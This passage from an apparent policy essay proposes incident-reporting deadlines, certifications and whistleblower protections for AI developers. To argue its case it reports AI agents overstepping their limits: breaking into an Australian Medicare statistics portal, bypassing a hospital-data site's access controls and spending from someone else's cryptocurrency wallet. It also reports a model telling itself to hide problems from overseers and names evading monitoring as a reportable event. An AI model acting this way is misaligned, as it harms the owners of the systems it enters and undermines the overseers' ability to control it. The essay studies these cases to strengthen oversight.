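Management might also never tell the board about the objection, and the directors would then sign a false statement in good faith. The private meeting makes this less likely, so it should be compulsory, unlike the one in OIG's 2026 template.

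Managers should sign separate statements before each major release. The head of safety would certify that the report describes the tests accurately and includes the team's objections. The executive who approved the release would certify that they had read the report. A head of safety who opposed the release could then sign without endorsing it.

### What to report, and how fast

A CIA's reportable events are mostly probable violations of law. That definition suits AI developers badly, because a model can do something alarming without anyone having clearly broken a law. An agreement could instead require a report when, during training, testing or use:

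- a model enters a computer system, account or set of data without the owner's permission
- a model evades or disables the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this
- someone steals a model's weights or gains unauthorized access to them
- the company uses or releases a model without a test or safeguard that its framework requires
- a model probably contributed to a death or serious injury

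The table compares this draft with existing rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company's CIA | Probable violation of health-program or drug-marketing law, among others | 30 days after the company determines that it happened | OIG |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
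| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the company determines that it happened | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
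| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned behavior that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | The public |
| Draft for an AI agreement | The five events above | 72 hours for a first notice; 30 days for a full report | The state, and anyone whose system or data the model reached |

California's triggers for incident reports are narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if someone is hurt. Deception by a model counts only if there is evidence that the model materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgment first. The EU code covers more, but it applies mainly to models on the European market.

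### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

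OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that there was no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

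The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for about the first 54 days, but did for the remaining 29. None of the rules in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Nobody was hurt, so California's deadline would not have applied, and the EU code would probably not have covered an internal model's attack on an Australian website.

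A standard CIA deadline would have helped little. If OpenAI determined on August 12 that the event was reportable, its email went out one day before the 30-day limit expired. The draft above would have required the first notice by August 15, which was 26 days before OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It later apologized for the unauthorized access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A company can quickly tell a system's owner that a model got in, though it may need weeks to work out how the model did so and what it took. The owner may need that early notice to fix the hole before someone else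 finds it.

The 72 hours should therefore start when an employee first confirms that the model entered someone else's system. If they started with every automated alert, the company would spend its time reporting false alarms. If they started when the investigation ended, the company could delay the report by investigating longer.

A reporting deadline would not have affected the first 54 days. To address that period, the agreement would have to require the company to monitor its agents during training and testing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it now monitors all agent traffic during these runs and has cut models off from the live internet while they take place. An agreement could require both measures.

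The unread email shows that a deadline is not enough if nobody is assigned to receive the report. The Australian government itself was responsible for most of the nine-day delay in reaching the prime minister's office. A state supervising an AI developer would need its own version of OIG's staff monitors, including someone who responds at night. The developer would need to find the right security team at any organization its model had entered.

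Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for not notifying it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. A deadline in days would be easier to enforce. Officials also suggested a new crime for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. One of the 18 recommendations the government accepted is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behavior, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

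### The incidents OpenAI has published

By October 16, OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page. Most took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. It rated two of the four cases it added that week as critical. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In a case OpenAI did not rate as critical, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI found out in September.

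Both would be reportable under the draft definition, because the models used data or an account without permission. Other cases are less clear. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that wrote in notes to itself during training that it had no obligation to be "subservient", and another that told itself not to mention certain problems to its overseers. If the second model's notes helped it evade monitoring, the company would have to report them. Notes that had no effect and made-up citations could go in a log that the reviewer reads later.

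OpenAI publishes these cases under rules it adopted in September. Any employee can flag a suspected case and, if overruled, take it to senior leadership. The rules have produced some unflattering disclosures that no law required. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can choose not to disclose a case. The slower disclosure track, which has no fixed deadline, is generally for complex cases involving third parties. An incident like the Medicare break-in, where an outsider most needs to know, could therefore take the longest to disclose. An agreement should require OpenAI to issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, a step that is currently optional.

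The company's log should record when a monitoring system or employee first noticed each incident, when someone confirmed it and when the company told the people affected. The reviewer could then calculate the delays from the log.

### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

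The law also requires large developers to run a channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The company must give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and must brief its officers and directors every quarter. This is already close to a CIA's disclosure program, and the monthly updates go beyond what the Veloxis agreement expressly requires.

The main gap in SB 53 is that it protects only some workers and some disclosures. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is mostly about illegal conduct. A contractor may have no protection under SB 53. By contrast, a CIA's disclosure program is open to any employee with any concern.

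The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect AI staff who report security vulnerabilities as well as violations of law. Under ARI's proposal, a statute would also protect whistleblowers, and a disclosure could lead the government to examine the company.

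### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. The company said in an October 9 statement that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

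The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

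According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the letter went to three bodies at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

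Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can act in good faith and still share something the company had good reason to protect, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing what the three shared and how OpenAI has treated similar cases.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is right, because an outside evaluator is not on its list of protected recipients. An agreement could also protect disclosures to the outside reviewer and to any evaluator the company has hired to investigate an incident. Employees could then answer the evaluator's questions about that incident without asking permission each time. Under such a term, the dispute over Korbak would have been narrower, because OpenAI would have had to show that he shared something unrelated to METR's investigation.

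That rule would not cover Balesni's work with other companies. OpenAI could reasonably want to control what its staff tell competitors, even about safety. It could instead approve in advance what staff on such a project may share, which would at least make it clearer whether an employee had broken the rules.

An agreement could also make dismissals easier to check. Just as a drug company must tell OIG when its compliance officer changes, an agreement could require an AI developer to tell the state when it dismisses anyone who tests models, investigates incidents or deals with the reviewer. The developer would give its reasons in confidence and keep the investigation file, and the reviewer could interview the former employee. A company that had to explain a dismissal would be less likely to use a confidentiality rule as a pretext for it, and the state would not need a veto.

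### Who would be paid to report?

Whistleblowers started most of the drug cases, and the law offered them a share of the money recovered. There is no comparable reward for reporting that an AI developer broke its safety framework. An employee whose evidence led to a penalty under SB 53 would get no share of the penalty, and neither Grassley's bill nor ARI's proposal includes a reward.

Existing whistleblower rewards cover parts of the problem. The False Claims Act covers lies to federal customers. When a tip leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. The SEC's rewards will matter more as frontier developers go public, because a false claim about safety tests could mislead investors. But a developer that skipped a test without lying to federal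 customers or investors would not be liable under the False Claims Act or securities law.

The nearest proposal in AI policy is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced by two senators in 2025, which would give people who report illegal exports of advanced chips a share of the resulting fines. A legislature could use the same design for safety violations, but the fines would have to be much larger. If an employee received 15% to 30% of California's maximum penalty, the award for one violation would be $150,000 to $300,000, which may be far less than a senior researcher would lose in unvested stock. The same share of the $166 million penalty calculated earlier for a report 90 days late at Anthropic would be about $25 million to $50 million.

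Awards that large could tempt an employee to let a small violation grow before reporting it, or to skip the internal channel. The securities regulator partly addresses the second problem by letting an employee who reports internally go to the regulator within 120 days and still be treated as having reported on the date of the internal report. An AI agreement could copy this rule, with a much shorter period for a danger that might cause harm within four months.

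A settlement alone cannot give employees a right to sue on the government's behalf, but it could require the developer to pay part of any penalty into a fund for staff whose reports exposed the breach. The state should run the fund, since employees might not trust the company to reward them for costing it money.

### Secrets, paperwork and candor

The state does not have to publish the reports it receives. Developers will object that the reports could expose trade secrets, and some would contain details of training methods that a rival would want. ARI's proposal would keep filings on automated AI research confidential, exempt their trade secrets from public records requests and require public summaries only of the less commercially sensitive safety information. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five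 years.

Revealing security weaknesses is a more serious danger. If OpenAI had announced the flaw in the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed it, anyone could have tried to exploit it. Australian officials worried that the company would go public before the government was ready. This is a good reason to delay a public report, but a private warning to the website's owner reduces the danger. The owner should get the technical details, but the first notice to the state can omit them so that the state's files do not become a collection of working attacks.

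Certification could also become mere paperwork, as it can at drug companies, and a few certifications about specific tests would be better than a long list of vague ones. If three people sign a statement for each of about 17 major releases over five years, and the board adopts five resolutions, the company would produce about 56 signed documents, compared with the 97 expected under the Veloxis agreement. The work behind each signature would be a greater burden than the signing, but much of that work is testing the developer has already promised to do.

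The objection about candor is harder to answer. If written objections go to the state, managers may ask safety staff to raise them by phone, much as Novartis's compliance chief once advised. Staff may also soften their criticism to avoid causing trouble for colleagues. ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and an agreement could apply the same rule to objections. It would instead penalize the company for leaving out an objection or punishing the person who wrote it. But a truthful report could still lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad press.

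Incident reports depend less on candor at an AI developer than at a drug company, because AI agents leave logs. OpenAI found doubts in two models' recorded reasoning, one about whether it was ethical to bypass the hospital website's controls and the other about whether the model had permission to spend the cryptocurrency. Drug companies have no such record of a sales representative's reasoning. An agreement should require the developer to keep these logs for several years and let the reviewer search them, so that the reviewer can find incidents even if nobody at the company reports them.
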